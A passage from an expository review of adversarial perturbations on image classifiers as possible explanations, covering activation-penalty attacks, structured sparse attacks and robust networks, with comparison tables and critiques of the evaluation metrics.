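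This objection depends on how distance is measured, though. The closest picture by ℓ2 may differ from the original by faint noise, while a distance that accounts for objects could favour a more meaningful change. Freiesleben suggests measuring distance in the features of a network's late layers, but doubts that this would be enough. Many of those features have no clear meaning, and adversarial pictures look almost identical to the originals, so they should be close to them under any good distance.

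### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, had already tried a version of this. In a deep network, a change can grow from layer to layer. If it doubles at each of ten layers, it ends up about 1,000 times as large. Attacks can exploit this growth to change the label without changing anything that people would recognise. To prevent this, Elliott and colleagues penalise changes in the network's internal activations:

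$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l}\big\|C^{(l)}(x')-C^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the original class's lead over its closest rival, and $T$ is −2 in most of the tests, so the attack is designed to put the rival 2 points ahead. The middle term adds up the changes in the activations $C^{(l)}$ of the chosen layers, and the last term limits the change to the picture. People see a heatmap of the perturbation rather than the perturbed picture. The heatmap is made by averaging the squared change over the three colour channels at each pixel and blurring the result.

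With the penalty, the changes settle on objects. In one example, the heatmap highlights a butterfly and leaves out the flowers around it. Elliott and colleagues also ran four standard tests of heatmaps:

| Test | No penalty | With penalty | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 46% | 43% | 48% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
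| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% |

The localisation test draws a box around the largest highlighted region and compares it with the true box around the object. The deletion test turns the highest-scoring pixels grey one by one and measures how quickly the classifier's response drops. The insertion test restores those pixels to a blurred copy of the image. In the pointing game, the heatmap's highest point has to lie on the object.

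The penalty helped in all four tests, though Grad-CAM was still slightly better in two. The gain in localisation is small and depends on which layers the attack penalises, with errors ranging from 42.5% to 57.4% in the published version of the paper. Elliott and colleagues also appear to have chosen the layers using half of the images in the final localisation test, which may make the result look better than it is.

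These tests mostly measure whether the heatmap locates the object. Elliott and colleagues list as failures heatmaps that highlight the children near a tricycle, the pipes of a rain barrel and the people in front of a mountain. If the classifier uses children as evidence for "tricycle", highlighting them is correct, and a localisation test penalises an accurate explanation. The deletion test is better here because it checks the effect on the classifier. But even an accurate heatmap of the butterfly doesn't show what about the butterfly would have to differ for the classification to change.

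It is unclear whether the penalty made the perturbations easier to see. Elliott and colleagues write that it forces larger perturbations that remain imperceptible, but they report no test with viewers. If both versions of the attack find their best solution and reach the same margin, the penalty can only increase the ℓ2 norm or leave it unchanged, because the version without the penalty already has the smallest norm possible.

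However, the perturbation might even become less visible to people, because the penalty resembles LPIPS, which matched viewers' answers in the timed test much better than ℓ2 did. A perturbation could therefore be larger by ℓ2 but harder to notice. The results show at least that a perturbation can become easier to interpret without being deliberately made more visible.

### Grouping the changed pixels

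Xu and colleagues divide a picture into small squares and add a penalty for each square that the attack changes. The penalty is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the squares:

$$g(\delta) = \sum_{G}\|\delta_G\|_2$$

Changing four pixels by 1 each adds 2 to the penalty if they are all in one square and 4 if each is in a different square. The attack therefore tends to change a few squares and leave the rest alone. In the ImageNet tests, the squares were 13 pixels wide.

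In one example, the attack makes the classifier label an ostrich as a unicycle, and the changed squares follow the shape of a unicycle's frame. In another, it makes the classifier label a handwritten 4 as a 3, mainly by changing pixels that belong to the shape of a 3. Changes like these come closer to showing what an image would need to contain to get the new label, as a counterfactual should.

The table compares the structured attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack in the average case. Both always succeeded. The norms are on the 0–1 scale.

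| Dataset | Attack | Values changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| | Structured | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| | Structured | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| | Structured | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

On ImageNet, the structured attack changed a fifth as many values and had a 23% smaller ℓ1 norm. But its ℓ2 norm was 56% larger, and its largest change to any value (the ℓ∞ norm) was about 19 on the 0–255 scale, up from about 8. Xu and colleagues write that their attack becomes sparse without doing worse in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, but on ImageNet, greater interpretability came with larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

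People may not notice the structured attack's changes. If the pictures were 299 pixels on a side, the usual size for the Inception V3 network that Xu and colleagues used, changing every value by one level on the 0–255 scale would give an ℓ2 norm of about 2, nearly twice that of the structured attack. In the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, people almost always missed perturbations with a budget of 1. But the structured attack concentrates its changes, so a square with changes of up to 19 levels could stand out against a clear sky. Only a test with viewers could show whether people notice it.

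The gain in interpretability is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues compute a class activation map, a coarse heatmap similar to Grad-CAM, and select the region it highlights. They score each perturbation by dividing its ℓ2 norm inside this region by its total ℓ2 norm. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the average score was 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.77 for their own.

If the region covers 42% of the picture, a perturbation spread evenly over the whole picture scores √0.42, or 0.65, as much as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Scores therefore need to be compared with this baseline, and even then they measure only where the changes are. The unicycle frame is better evidence that the changes are meaningful, but it is a single example. The same distinction between location and meaning applies to *GSE*, the 2025 attack by Sadiku and colleagues.

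### Large perturbations of robust networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found perturbations that people can recognise as features of another class. They ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, with budgets mostly far above those used in training:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ in training | ℓ∞ for the pictures | ℓ2 in training | ℓ2 for the pictures |
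|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77 | 77 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 32 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 64 | 1 | 40 |

The ℓ∞ budgets are on the 0–255 scale and the ℓ2 budgets on the 0–1 scale. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

For the adversarially trained networks, the attacked pictures often looked like examples of another class, while for the ordinary networks they looked like noisy versions of the originals. Tsipras and colleagues judged this by eye, but the comparison is informative because all the networks were attacked with the same perturbation budgets. A large, visible perturbation isn't necessarily meaningful, because whether people can understand it also depends on the network.

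The theory in the same paper suggests why. Suppose one strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95% of the time, while 10,000 weak features each average only 0.03 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the randomness and gives over 99% accuracy. But an attack that shifts each weak feature by 0.06 reverses the average and reduces accuracy to below 1%. A person would hardly notice such a shift in any one feature.

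A classifier that relies on the strong feature is only 95% accurate, but an attacker has to change that feature by at least 1 to affect the label. That is about 17 times 0.06, and the change is to a single feature that a person could read. In this example, the more interpretable perturbation is also more visible. Robust training makes the classifier rely on a feature that people can recognise, and the attacker needs a larger change to alter that feature enough to affect the label.

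The example also shows that an imperceptible perturbation can be faithful to the model. The weak features predict the label, and the attack reveals that the classifier uses them. But people have no concept for the average of 10,000 faint signals, and magnifying the perturbation wouldn't help them form one.

The changes to the real pictures were also highly visible. For a 224 × 224 colour picture, an ℓ2 norm of 40 corresponds to a typical change of about 26 levels in every value. Viewers in the side-by-side test by Shah and colleagues saw a marked difference at a budget of 16. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, a 2020 follow-up, reports that training on larger perturbations gives more interpretable heatmaps and attacks. If so, the networks that produce recognisable changes also resist larger attacks.

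Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation at these budgets can change what the picture shows. If a picture of a dog now looks like a cat and the classifier says "cat", the label is no longer wrong, so the picture is no longer an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. It isn't a strict counterfactual either, because PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget rather than the closest picture with a new label. It can still work as an explanation if people see it next to the original.

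Much smaller changes may also explain a robust network. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss at unchanged pictures. It looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other recognisable features for adversarially trained ones. An invisibly small step along that gradient would show the same pattern when magnified, though it usually wouldn't change the label, because adversarial training makes the network resist such steps.

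The interesting perturbation sizes are just above the training budget, which was only 1.3 levels on Restricted ImageNet. People in the bird survey found perturbations of about 2 levels hard to detect. If perturbations of that size change a robust network's labels and still look meaningful when magnified, they would explain its decisions without being easy to see in the pictures. The published examples are at 64 levels, so they don't settle whether this is possible.
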